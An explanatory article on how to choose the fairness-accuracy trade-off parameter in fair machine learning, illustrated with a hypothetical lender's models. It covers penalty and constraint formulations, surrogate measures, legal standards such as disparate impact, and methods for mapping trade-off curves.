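# Choosing the trade-off parameter in fairness-aware machine learning: methods, legal standards and institutional practice

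## What the fairness parameter controls

Fairness-aware machine learning deals with predictive models whose decisions fall unequally on different groups of people. Lenders, employers, insurers and courts use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan or an interview, what a policy costs, or whether a defendant goes free before trial. A model fitted only for accuracy often favours one group over another. The groups may really differ in the outcome, the records may reflect the prejudices of the people who made them, or one group may be too small for the algorithm to learn its patterns. Researchers have developed many methods to reduce this difference in treatment. Most sacrifice some accuracy, and most have a setting, the trade-off parameter, that controls how strongly the method reduces the difference. Researchers have usually left users to choose its value.

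### Groups and disparities

A classifier is a rule that takes facts about a person and returns one of a few possible answers. A lender's classifier might use income, past payments and the size of the loan to predict whether an applicant will repay, and approve or refuse the loan on that basis. A learning algorithm builds the rule from past cases whose outcome the lender knows. Accuracy is the share of cases the rule gets right, and it can be misleading. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a classifier that predicts "no fatal traffic accident" for everybody, which is nearly always right but useless for judging risk.

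A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic that anti-discrimination law covers, such as race, sex, religion or disability. Deleting that characteristic from the data can do little to reduce differences in how a model treats groups. Many other facts about a person correlate weakly with sex or race, and together they can identify the person's group with high accuracy. In *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) predicted which people in a set of US census records earned more than $50,000 a year. Their ordinary model labelled men as high earners 18.9 percentage points more often than women. With sex removed from the inputs, the gap was 18.4 points.

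That figure is a selection-rate gap, the difference in percentage points between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Researchers say demographic parity holds when the gap is zero. The adverse impact ratio is the disadvantaged group's rate divided by the comparison group's, and US employment regulators compare it with a four-fifths benchmark. The same gap can correspond to different ratios. For example, approval rates of 60% and 48% give a gap of 12 points and a ratio of 0.80, while rates of 20% and 8% give the same gap but a ratio of 0.40.

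Neither measure takes any account of who would have repaid. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, pressed two complaints about this, both of which they credited to earlier work by Dwork and colleagues. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving creditworthy people in one group and unqualified people in the other, so long as the percentages matched. And where the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect forecast. Their alternative, equal opportunity, considers only the people who would repay and requires the same chance of approval for them in both groups:

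Pr(approve | group A, would repay) = Pr(approve | group B, would repay)

The equal opportunity difference is the gap between two groups' approval rates, counting only people who would repay. If a lender approves 90% of those people in one group and 80% in the other, the difference is 10 percentage points. The measure's weakness is that it depends on knowing who would repay. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and if past decisions distorted the records, the measure will be distorted too.

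### One lender, six models

A hypothetical lender checks its models on 10,000 test applicants, who are past applicants whose records it kept out of training. Group A has 8,000 of them and group B has 2,000. The lender has six candidate models. M0, the baseline, was built for performance alone, and M1 to M5 were built with increasing emphasis on reducing the disparity. Every model approves 60% of group A, or 4,800 people.

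| Model | Accuracy | Wrong decisions | Approved in B | Selection-rate gap | Adverse impact ratio | Extra wrong decisions per point of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 84.0% | 1,600 | 42% (840) | 18 points | 0.70 | – |
| M1 | 83.9% | 1,610 | 45% (900) | 15 points | 0.75 | 3.3 |
| M2 | 83.6% | 1,640 | 48% (960) | 12 points | 0.80 | 10 |
| M3 | 83.0% | 1,700 | 51% (1,020) | 9 points | 0.85 | 20 |
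| M4 | 81.9% | 1,810 | 54% (1,080) | 6 points | 0.90 | 37 |
| M5 | 79.5% | 2,050 | 58% (1,160) | 2 points | 0.97 | 60 |

None of the six beats another on both accuracy and disparity, so all of them sit on the lender's trade-off curve.

Moving from M0 to M2 lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, which is a net increase of 40 wrong decisions among 10,000 applicants, and adds 120 approvals in group B. A wrong decision is either a loan to somebody who defaults or a refusal to somebody who would have paid, so each new approval either adds an error or removes one. If the decisions on group A stay the same, then on balance 80 of the 120 would default and 40 would repay. A lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan will not weigh the two kinds of error equally.

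The errors change in kind between M3 and M4, where the lender makes 110 more wrong decisions but approves only 60 more people. The new approvals can account for at most 60 of those errors. The remaining errors, at least 50, must come from the model sorting other applicants less accurately than before, in group A, group B or both.

### A price or a limit

Write θ for the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, L(θ) for its prediction error and U(θ) for its disparity, by whichever measure the user has picked. The trade-off parameter then comes in two main forms. The penalty form is

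minimise L(θ) + λU(θ)

where λ, the penalty weight, multiplies the disparity and adds it to the error. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, use this form for insurance pricing, among other tasks. At λ = 0 training pursues accuracy alone, and at very large λ the predictions become nearly identical across groups. The constraint form is

minimise L(θ) subject to U(θ) ≤ ε

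where ε, the tolerance, is the largest disparity the user will accept.

The lender's table shows how λ and the tolerance ε relate. Let L be the number of wrong decisions and U the gap in points. With λ set to 15, the totals for M0 to M5 are 1,870, 1,835, 1,820, 1,835, 1,900 and 2,080, so M2 has the lowest total. A tolerance of 12 points also selects M2, the most accurate model within that limit. The results match because a λ of 15 accepts up to 15 extra wrong decisions for each point of gap closed, and the last column of the table shows that the step to M2 adds 10 per point while the step to M3 adds 20. λ is therefore the number of extra wrong decisions accepted for each point by which ε is tightened. Any λ between 10 and 20 selects M2, and a lender that insists on 9 points instead of 12 has in effect accepted 20 extra wrong decisions per point. If the limit does not bind, as with a tolerance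 of 20 points here, the corresponding λ is zero and the baseline model is kept.

The number 15 is meaningful only because the units are wrong decisions and percentage points. Real training programs replace both measures with smoother approximations, so the same λ produces a different amount of fairness.

The two forms can also select different models. Suppose M1 had made 1,630 wrong decisions instead of 1,610. It would still be more accurate than M2 and less disparate than M0, and a tolerance of 15 points would still select it. But no value of λ would select it, because M1 beats M0 only if λ is above 10 and beats M2 only if λ is below 3.3. A user who tried penalty weights one after another would see the choice jump from M0 to M2 and would not discover M1.

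Researchers still disagree over whether to use a hard limit or a penalty. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, favour hard limits. They argue that penalty weights are laborious to tune, because the user must train a model, check the disparity, adjust λ and train again, and the result may still miss the target. Lee and colleagues favour the penalty because it gives control over the whole range of trade-offs, though they concede that choosing λ "can sometimes be challenging" and devote part of their paper to calibrating it. A tolerance seems easier to defend to a regulator or a board, because people can debate a limit of "no more than 12 points" more readily than a penalty weight of 15, which needs explaining even with a table.

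### The legal vocabulary

Much of the technical work borrows its terms from US anti-discrimination law. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a neutral practice that lacks adequate justification, regardless of intent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), courts decide disparate impact claims in three steps. The complainant must show that a specific practice causes a substantial disparity. The defendant must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. If it does, the complainant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need. The Service's example is a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall, which excludes far more women than men. The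 employer answers that workers have to reach the shelves, and the applicants reply that step stools would let shorter workers do so. For the invented lender, M0 is the challenged practice, predicting repayment is the business need, and M1 to M5 are possible less discriminatory alternatives. The US Department of Justice (DOJ) now argues, in its Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), that the doctrine raises constitutional problems in employment law.

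### Where the parameter came from

Kamishima and colleagues gave the penalty form one of its first concrete versions, the "prejudice remover". They added a fairness term to logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, and minimised

−L(Θ) + ηR(Θ) + (λ/2)‖Θ‖²

L measures how well the model fits the data, which is why it has a minus sign, and R measures how much a person's predicted class reveals about their sex. η is the fairness weight. λ is an ordinary guard against overfitting and is fixed at 1 throughout. Anyone who assumes that λ means the same thing in every paper could adjust the wrong parameter.

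On the census records, raising η from 0 to 5, 15 and 30 reduced the selection-rate gap from 18.9 percentage points to 14.3, 5.0 and 1.0. Accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.2%, 80.1% and 76.9%. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women in the data were high earners, and women made up a third of the records, so roughly 24% of everyone earned a high income. A rule that labelled everyone a low earner would therefore have been right about 76% of the time. At η = 30, the model had nearly closed the gap but was only about one percentage point more accurate than that rule.

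Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, explain why this happens. A model that gives everybody the same prediction has no disparity under any of the penalties they studied, so as the weight grows, training moves towards a constant prediction, which they call "perfectly fair but trivial". Users therefore rarely want the highest weight, even if they care only about the gap, because a lender can achieve equal approval rates by approving nobody.

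The scale of η gave users little guidance in choosing a value. Kamishima and colleagues tried values up to 30 on the census records and up to 300 on artificial data, where the results became unstable above 200. The open-source toolkit AIF360 includes their method, with η set to 1.0 by default and described only as "fairness penalty parameter". The smallest value in the original table of results was five times that default, and even that value left three quarters of the gap in place.

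*Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) sets a limit on unfairness instead of adding a penalty for it. The adverse impact ratio is hard to constrain directly because it depends on how many people fall on each side of the approval line, and that count jumps or stays flat as the model changes. As a substitute, the method limits the covariance between group membership and an applicant's distance above or below the line. Training minimises L(θ) while keeping this covariance between −c and c. Lowering c towards zero raises the ratio and tends to reduce accuracy. Zafar and colleagues also noted that the same problem can be written in penalty form, where Lagrange multipliers weight the constraints as λ does.

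Khatti and colleagues explain why covariance is an imperfect substitute. Capping it limits the difference between the two groups' average distances from the line, but groups with the same average can have different approval rates. For example, a group with a few members far above the line and most just below it can have the same average as a group spread evenly around it, but a lower approval rate. Zafar and colleagues observed the link between c and the ratio only in experiments, so a user who sets c still has to measure the gap in approval rates afterwards.

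Two other things in their paper have lasted better. One is a reversed version of the problem, with the limit placed on accuracy:

minimise |covariance| subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ)L(θ\*)

where θ\* is the baseline model and γ is the extra loss the user will accept, so that γ = 0.05 permits a loss 5% above the baseline's. They designed this version with the business-need step of disparate impact law in mind: the firm states the performance it needs, and the method finds the least disparate model that delivers it. The other is an observation about who pays. On the census data their classifiers closed the gap by moving women into the favourable class and men out of it. On a bank's marketing data they closed it entirely by taking favourable decisions away from the better-off group, because that cost less accuracy. The ratio improves either way. The invented lender's models hold group A at 60% throughout,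 so every change in its ratio is a change in approvals for group B, and real methods do not behave so neatly unless somebody makes them.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) did the most to join the two forms. Its method works with nearly any learning algorithm because it changes the penalties the algorithm trains on, not the algorithm itself. The user sets ε. The procedure trains an ordinary classifier and compares each group's approval rate with the overall rate. Where the difference exceeds ε, it puts more weight on that violation, which lowers the training penalty for approvals in one group and raises it in the other. It then retrains, and repeats these steps until neither a different classifier nor a different set of weights would improve matters by more than a small margin. These weights are the λ of the penalty form, and the procedure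 finds them, so the user doesn't have to guess.

The output is a set of classifiers with a probability attached to each, and a random draw decides which one handles a given applicant. This makes it possible to reach trade-offs that the penalty form misses. In the altered example, no λ could select M1, which made 1,630 errors. A coin toss between M0 and M2 approves 45% of group B on average with 1,620 errors, which is better than M1. However, two identical applicants can get different answers. For users who would rather not explain that, Agarwal and colleagues offer a simpler method, which is to train one classifier for each of several λ values and select the one "with the desired tradeoff between accuracy and fairness", but they give no advice on which trade-off to choose.

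They ran the procedure on four data sets with tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1. Error rates varied much less than disparities did, and almost every method could cut the disparity substantially without much loss of accuracy. The exception was predicting who held a prestigious occupation from Dutch census records, which had the largest relative rise in errors. In their theory, the tolerance also absorbs sampling error. A small group's approval rate is a noisy estimate, and the tolerance needed typically shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's size in the data. For a group of a few hundred people, setting ε near zero mostly fits the model to noise. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method to decisions with more than two possible outcomes.

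Even a tolerance can be misread, because Agarwal and colleagues measure each group against the overall approval rate, while most people who talk about a gap mean the difference between two groups. AIF360 includes a version of their method in which the user enters a "difference bound". According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on methods of this kind, the difference between two groups can reach twice that value. The discrepancy is smaller for the invented lender, but it still changes which model is chosen. Suppose the lender wants a gap of no more than 12 points between the groups and enters 0.12. M1 passes because its overall approval rate is 57% and group B's is 45%, exactly 12 points lower, even though the gap between the groups is 15 points. To get M2, the lender would have to enter 0.096.

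## Why no single value can be recommended for all uses

The number a user enters often doesn't match the gap that results, as in AIF360, which is one reason nobody can name a value of λ or ε that suits every model. Most of the obstacles are technical, and a careful user can work around some of them. One is moral, because somebody has to decide what a narrower gap is worth, and better engineering does not settle that.

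### The weight has no unit of its own

In the lender's table, a λ of 15 selected M2, with error counted in wrong decisions and the gap in percentage points. Many training programs instead average the error over the cases. With 10,000 applicants, that makes the error 10,000 times smaller, so λ must shrink by the same factor to keep the balance. If a program records a gap of 12 percentage points as 0.12, λ must be 100 times larger to compensate.

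| Error | Gap | λ equivalent to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Total wrong decisions | Percentage points | 15 |
| Total wrong decisions | Fraction | 1,500 |
| Average per applicant | Percentage points | 0.0015 |
| Average per applicant | Fraction | 0.15 |

All four settings select M2. If a user copied the value 15 into a program that averages the error and measures the gap in points, the program would select M5. The user would be accepting 150,000 extra wrong decisions for each point of reduction in the gap, which is far more than the number of applicants.

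Raising λ strengthens the correction in some methods and weakens it in others. In Khatti and colleagues' formulation, it weakens the correction, and an infinite λ removes the penalty entirely. Other methods square the disparity, as *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) does in its experiments on loan defaults, so the penalty for each additional point depends on the size of the gap. Closing the gap from 18 points to 17 reduces the penalty by 35λ, while closing it from 3 to 2 reduces it by only 5λ.

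*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, states that a coefficient "has no meaning on its own". It only weighs one quantity against another, and the two may have different units. When there are several disparities to control, the user has to choose all the coefficients jointly.

Rescaling helps up to a point. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with values of λ close to the baseline model's error divided by its penalty, which makes the two terms similar in size at first. They applied their method to motor insurance claims and to COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants in Florida that researchers use to predict reoffending. If their published accuracy score stands in for the training error, the ratio for one of their penalties is about 16 on COMPAS and 130 on the insurance data. The weights they finally chose for that penalty were 25 and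 40, so the ratio is a sensible starting point for a search but would not have been a good replacement for one.

### The number set is not the disparity obtained

A tolerance seems to avoid the problem, since 12 points is 12 points. But many methods cap a stand-in for the gap, usually the covariance, which *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) writes as

Cov(z, f(x)) = E[z · f(x)] − E[z] · E[f(x)]

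where z is 1 for members of one group and 0 for the other, f(x) is the applicant's score and E is an average. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes what such "linear relaxations" have in common: they put the raw score where the yes-or-no decision should be.

Two groups can have equal average scores but very different approval rates. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score above zero. Five applicants in group A score 1, 1, 1, −1 and −2, and five in group B score 4, −1, −1, −1 and −1. Both groups average zero, so the covariance is zero and the model satisfies any cap on it. Yet the lender approves 60% of group A and 20% of group B.

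*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) calls this discrepancy the "surrogate-fairness gap" and finds that it tends to be larger for stand-ins without an upper bound, such as covariance. A sigmoid, which maps every score to between 0 and 1, limits the influence of the one very high score. In the example, the sigmoid gives averages of 0.52 and 0.41. This difference of about 10 points is better than zero but still well below the real gap of 40 points.

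Training can also meet a tighter covariance cap partly by shrinking the scores, because halving every score halves the covariance without changing any decision. At the limit, every score is zero and the model is useless. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) found that two well-known proxies for the real gap led to solutions close to this useless model, while a closer approximation gave a better trade-off at every penalty strength. However, closer approximations tend to leave many people almost exactly on the approval line, where a slight change in the data can reverse their decisions and reopen the gap.

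### The same weight on different data

Even with common units and an exact measure of disparity, the error added by closing a gap would depend on the data. Berk and colleagues tested this in 2017 on six data sets. They rescaled the penalty so that each baseline model scored 1, then defined the "price of fairness" as the lowest error possible with a penalty of at most a fraction α of the baseline's, divided by the baseline's error. For the invented lender, halving the gap to 9 points means choosing M3. If error is the number of wrong decisions, the ratio is 1,700/1,600, or about 1.06.

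Even on a common scale, the accuracy lost by tightening the limit on unfairness varied between datasets. The loss was small on COMPAS and on a set of prison sentences, but it rose steadily on records of law students and of crime in US communities. Berk and colleagues concluded that the trade-off lacked prescriptive "universals".

A later comparison, *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It trained the same small neural network on four data sets, raising λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Fairness was measured as a ratio between groups' predictions, where 1 means parity. The ratios below are the baseline values for four versions of this measure that use only predictions.

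| Data | Task | Baseline accuracy | Baseline ratios | As λ rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | High income | 84.9% | 0.46–0.49 | Accuracy fairly stable at first, then clearer losses |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | 96.6% | 0.55–0.64 | Losses that depended on the measure's starting point |
| MEPS | Heavy use of medical care | 86.6% | 0.50–0.56 | A slight gain in accuracy, then visible losses |
| German Credit | Creditworthiness | about 80% | 0.57–0.71 | Erratic, though accuracy tended to fall |

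German Credit has only 1,000 records, and its curves fluctuated so much that Rahman and colleagues doubled the range of λ to 2.0 to capture the variation. No measure consistently required the smallest trade-off to improve. They attribute this to the small sample and the risk of overfitting, and they advise careful tuning wherever data are scarce. Lenders with small loan books can expect the same problem, and they are also the most likely to want a ready-made value.

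One general explanation is that the loss depends on how far a measure starts from its target, because a larger gap needs more correction.

The 96.6% accuracy in the COMPAS row is somewhat suspect. Lee and colleagues' unpenalised model was right about 66% of the time on COMPAS, so the higher figure suggests that the inputs included something close to the outcome being predicted. The comparison between fairness measures on that data set is still useful. In a case study, Rahman and colleagues chose λ = 3 for two imagined stakeholders, one who wanted similar predictions across groups and one who wanted similar predictions among people who really did reoffend. With the same data and weight, accuracy fell by about half a point to 96.1% under the first measure and by nearly four points to 93.0% under the second.

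Lee and colleagues' results show that whether a weight appears to transfer well between datasets can depend on the measure used. At λ = 10, one of their penalties cut the divergence between groups' prediction distributions by 74% on COMPAS and 73% on the insurance data, but it cut the share of the variation in predictions that lay between groups by 35% on COMPAS and 74% on the insurance data. Their other penalty, at the same λ, cut that share by 62% on COMPAS.

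A weight may not even carry over from one part of a data set to another. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* describes an attempt to tune the weight, λ, on 25 splits of a loan-default data set. Small increases in λ often produced a model that predicted default for everybody or for nobody. The disparity also differed widely between the validation data, used for tuning, and the test data. Changing the form of the penalty did not help, and the researchers gave up on tuning λ for that task.

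### Models that no weight selects

Better scaling does not help with a model like the altered M1, which a tolerance selects and no λ does. The same thing happens with these three models, with the gap in points and the error in percent:

| Model | Gap | Error | Total at λ = 0.3 | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 10 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Q | 10 | 16 | 19 | 21 | 23 |
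| R | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Q beats P only if 16 + 10λ is less than 10 + 20λ, which requires λ above 0.6. It beats R only if 16 + 10λ is less than 20, which requires λ below 0.4. No value of λ meets both conditions, so minimizing the weighted sum never selects Q. A tolerance of 10 does select Q, because P exceeds that limit and R makes more errors than Q.

*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) restates a lemma by Menon and Williamson that a limit on disparity is equivalent to a penalty with a suitable λ. The arithmetic above shows that this equivalence does not hold for every list of finished models, but it can hold when the user may also mix models at random, as Agarwal and colleagues do. Choosing between P and R by coin toss gives an average gap of 10 and an average error of 15, which beats Q. At λ = 0.5, this mixture ties for the lowest total with P, R and every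 other mixture of the two, so a suitable λ exists but doesn't determine which of them to use.

Under the lemma, a user who changes a limit on the difference between groups has to change only the weight. If the limit is on the ratio, as with the four-fifths benchmark, the penalty term also depends on the limit, so a user who moved from 0.8 to 0.9 would have to change both the weight and the penalty term.

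One way to avoid these problems is to set the tolerance and let a program find λ. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) does this for a method that condenses many variables into a few. Its procedure repeatedly halves the search interval to find the λ at which the worst-served group's extra error meets the target. This relies on that error changing continuously with λ. With P, Q and R, the search would converge on λ = 0.5, where the gap jumps from 20 to 0, and would never find a gap of 10.

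### Published defaults

Most authors who discuss the choice of trade-off parameter decline to recommend a value. Lee and colleagues call the choice "fully exogenous", meaning that it must come from outside the method, and describe their own choice for COMPAS as "purely arbitrary".

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, present a method for lenders that uses two limits. The first, α, caps the share of defaulters whom the lender approves. The second, ε, caps the difference between groups in the share of good borrowers whom the lender refuses. They concede that there is "no one-size-fits-all rule" for either limit, but offer two reference points for ε, the four-fifths benchmark and a tolerance of around 20% that they say is common in various fields.

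The four-fifths benchmark and the 20% figure are weak guides to ε. The four-fifths benchmark is a ratio of selection rates, while ε is a difference in rates among good borrowers. A ratio of 0.8 can correspond to a difference of 18 points (90% and 72%) or 6 points (30% and 24%). The 20% figure also fails on Fan and colleagues' own example, a set of Taiwanese credit card records with sex as the protected characteristic. The average disparity was 1.7 points for an ordinary model and 5.0 points for a model with only the cap on approved defaulters. Fan and colleagues used a tolerance of 5 points; a tolerance of 20 would have changed neither model.

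Their simulations also show that limits are hard to turn into weights. To compare their method with one that takes penalty weights, they tried combinations of weights on 20,000 simulated cases until they found one that met both limits. Over 1,000 new training runs, the average results stayed close to the limits, but 33% to 88% of individual models broke one limit or the other, depending on the setting.

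In *CONFAIR*, Kulshrestha and Safro (2022) do suggest values between 0.01 and 0.001 as a "good" initial setting for their tolerance. In a support vector machine, a type of classifier, this tolerance limits the difference between the average positions of the two groups' successful cases, adjusted for spread. They also report the equal opportunity difference that each setting produced, so readers can test the advice.

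| Tolerance | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness limit | 0.129 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The default tolerance does not work equally well across datasets. At 0.001, the remaining difference is 0.3 points on Adult but 24 points on COMPAS, which is 240 times the tolerance. On Adult, even the loose setting of 0.1 left a difference of less than one point. German Credit had little disparity initially, and the changes there are within the variation between runs. On COMPAS, the best result came from a tolerance of zero, a setting that Kulshrestha and Safro criticise other researchers for assuming. The range may still be a reasonable place to start a search, which is all they claim for it. They describe setting the tolerance automatically as an open problem.

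### What a narrower gap is worth

Suppose λ meant the same thing everywhere. The invented lender is already in that position, because its table shows how many wrong decisions each step adds. Moving from M2 to M3 closes the gap by 3 points and adds 60 approvals in group B and 60 wrong decisions. If the decisions on group A stay the same, then on balance all 60 extra loans must go to people who default.

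People who accept every figure in the table can still disagree about whether to take that step, because the decision depends on how they interpret the gap. Rahman and colleagues describe two views. On the "infra-marginal" view, differences between groups reflect real differences in effort, ability or choice, so a lender should treat similar applicants alike and accept the gap that results. On the "intersectional" view, the differences come from overlapping disadvantages that society imposed, and they should be corrected. Someone who holds the first view would see 60 bad loans and no benefit. Someone who holds the second might accept those loans in order to open up credit to people whom lenders had shut out, or might object that a default also hurts the borrower.

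Automating the choice tends to make this judgement less visible. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) presents a random search that finds a penalty weight for each group by maximising a score. The score averages accuracy and fairness, using a weight α that the user supplies, after rescaling fairness between bounds that the researchers consider reasonable. The lender could use a similar score, with α at one half and the gap rescaled so that 18 points counts as 0 and 2 points as 1. M3 would then win if the worst acceptable accuracy were set at 79.5%, but M4 would win if it were set at 76%. Lowering this bound, which looks like a technical detail, would lead the lender to lend to 60 more people in group B and make 110 more mistakes.

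Economists sometimes propose settling such questions with a social welfare function, a formula that states how much society values each outcome. Fan and colleagues agree that this would be best in an ideal world, but they point out that social preferences are hard to measure and that the proxies used instead can mislead. Their own method lets the bank choose α and leaves ε to regulation or social norms.

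## Mapping the trade-offs that the data allow

Since no value of λ or ε suits every data set, a user must find out which trade-offs are available before choosing one. The lender's six models came from a small search of this kind. A search on real data often requires training hundreds of models, and the resulting curve shows only the best of the models trained. A wider search might find models that are more accurate and have smaller disparities between groups.

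### Drawing the curve

The user first splits the past cases into a training set, a validation set for comparing models and a test set for the final measurement. The user then trains a model for every combination of the trade-off parameter, λ, and the algorithm's ordinary settings (hyperparameters), such as the size of a neural network. In *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021) did this on four data sets. They combined three network shapes with two options for each of five other settings, which produced 96 ordinary models. For each fairness method, they combined the same settings with ten values of λ, which produced 960 models.

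The user then measures every model on the validation set and discards any that is dominated, meaning that another model is at least as good on both accuracy and disparity and better on at least one. If the lender trained a seventh model with 83.5% accuracy and a gap of 13 points, M2 would dominate it. The remaining models form the curve. Varying λ alone would miss a model like Q in the earlier example, so it helps to try a series of tolerances or to vary the other hyperparameters as well.

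The final figures have to come from the test set, because the model that scores best among many on the validation set has usually been lucky there. In *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) chose models for COMPAS that averaged 97 out of 100 for fairness on the validation data but only 42 on the test data. They attribute the drop to the small data set and a strict cap on false positives, which they set on the validation data.

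Even the test figures are uncertain. With 8,000 test applicants in group A and 2,000 in group B, the 95% margin of error on M2's 12-point gap is about plus or minus 2.4 points, mostly because group B is smaller. The margin on M2's accuracy is about 0.7 points, which is larger than the 0.4-point difference from M0. But both models were tested on the same applicants, so the lender can compare them more precisely by counting the applicants on whom they disagree. If they disagree on 120 applicants, and M2 is wrong on 80 of them and M0 on the other 40, M2 makes 40 more errors, with a margin of about 21. That would be enough to conclude that M2 is less accurate, though not by much.

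### Cheaper routes to the same curve

Training hundreds of large networks can take too much computation. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) instead train a single network that takes λ as an extra input. They draw new values of λ at random throughout training, and the network learns to minimise error plus λ times disparity for all of them. The user can then enter any λ and get roughly the model that separate training at that value would have produced. Taufiq and colleagues report that this reduces computation by a factor of ten or more. *You Only Debias Once* (2025) uses a similar method and reports trade-offs comparable to those of existing methods on census employment data.

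Taufiq and colleagues also put a confidence band around the curve, using more held-out cases. Suppose that at some λ the network is 83.6% accurate on 10,000 such cases, with a gap of 12 points. Their margin for accuracy, which requires almost no assumptions about the data, is about 1.4 points. If the margin for the gap is 5 points, the network very probably has at least 82.2% accuracy and a gap of at most 17 points, so the smallest achievable gap at 82.2% accuracy is very probably no more than 17 points. This upper edge of the band holds even if the network was badly trained.

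The lower edge is harder to establish because training may have missed a better model. The calculation needs both a lower bound on this network's gap and an estimate of how far the network falls short of the best one possible. A model above the resulting band probably has a larger gap than necessary, and a target below it is probably unattainable. On COMPAS, the same network produced two visibly different curves on two samples of test data, and both fell within the band. Someone who saw only the curves might have concluded that they came from two training methods, one better than the other.

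Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, object that a network of this kind has to be about twice as wide as an ordinary one to match separately trained models, which makes every later prediction more expensive. Their alternative adjusts the approval thresholds after training. An ordinary model first estimates each applicant's chance of repaying. Accuracy alone would favour approving everyone above 50%. To narrow the gap, the method uses

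threshold for A = 0.5 + t/(2p_A)

threshold for B = 0.5 − t/(2p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of all applicants. A binary search finds the smallest t that brings the gap within the tolerance.

If group A makes up 80% of applicants and group B 20%, a t of 0.04 gives thresholds of 52.5% for A and 40% for B. Group B's threshold moves four times as far from 50% because one percentage point of group B is 20 people, while one point of group A is 80. Approving someone with a 40% chance of repaying adds 0.2 expected errors, so approving one more point of group B adds 4 errors. Refusing someone with a 52.5% chance adds 0.05, so refusing one more point of group A also adds 4. In the lender's units, t is therefore a penalty weight, and 0.04 corresponds to a λ of 4.

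Changing the tolerance requires only new thresholds, which take far less computing than retraining. Earlier methods of this type tended to lose more accuracy than methods that build fairness into training. Sakata and Fukuchi reduce that loss by changing how the model represents applicants, so that more of them lie close to the thresholds of the fairest classifier. Loosening the tolerance slightly then changes many decisions and quickly recovers accuracy. On real data, their results were close to, and sometimes better than, those of methods that retrain for each tolerance. A US lender would also need to establish whether the law allows separate thresholds for different groups.

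### Fairness for free

Along the curve, reducing disparity always lowers accuracy, because the curve excludes any model that could be improved on one measure without worsening the other. Researchers disagree about whether the models that organisations build for accuracy alone lie on the curve. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, notes that a trade-off is inevitable in theory if the most accurate model makes different errors across groups and nobody can improve its accuracy for the worst-off group. In practice, researchers have improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or correcting for bias in the data they had.

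Islam and colleagues looked for ways to make models fairer without reducing accuracy or changing the data. They argued that this might be possible because a fairness penalty can stop a model from fitting quirks of its training data, which helps it on new cases, and because models with equal numbers of errors can distribute those errors differently between groups. For each data set, they took the most accurate of the 96 ordinary models as the baseline, then picked the fairest of the 960 fairness-aware models that was at least as accurate on the validation set. The table gives test results for one of their two methods, in which a second network is trained to predict people's groups from the first network's predictions, and the first network is penalised when the second succeeds.

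| Data | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, chosen model | Gap, baseline | Gap, chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (race) | 68.8% | 69.4% | 14.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Adult (sex) | 85.4% | 85.6% | 18.4 points | 14.9 points |
| Bank marketing (job) | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.7 points | 1.1 points |
| Patient records (age) | 86.0% | 86.4% | 39.7 points | 38.9 points |

Accuracy never fell, but the gap shrank substantially only on COMPAS. The ordinary models overfitted more on COMPAS than on the other data sets, so the penalty could help more there. The accuracy gains are too small to mean much. On COMPAS, about nine more people were classified correctly in a test set of roughly 1,400.

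The results also depended on the breadth of the search. When Islam and colleagues kept the baseline's other settings and tuned only λ, no model on Adult or the bank data was both fairer than the baseline and at least as accurate on the validation set, and only one on COMPAS met both conditions for most of the measures. The full search also tried ten times as many fairness-aware models as baseline models. They write that both methods improved every fairness measure when fully tuned, but in their results one method widened the gap by nationality on Adult from 6.0 points to 6.5.

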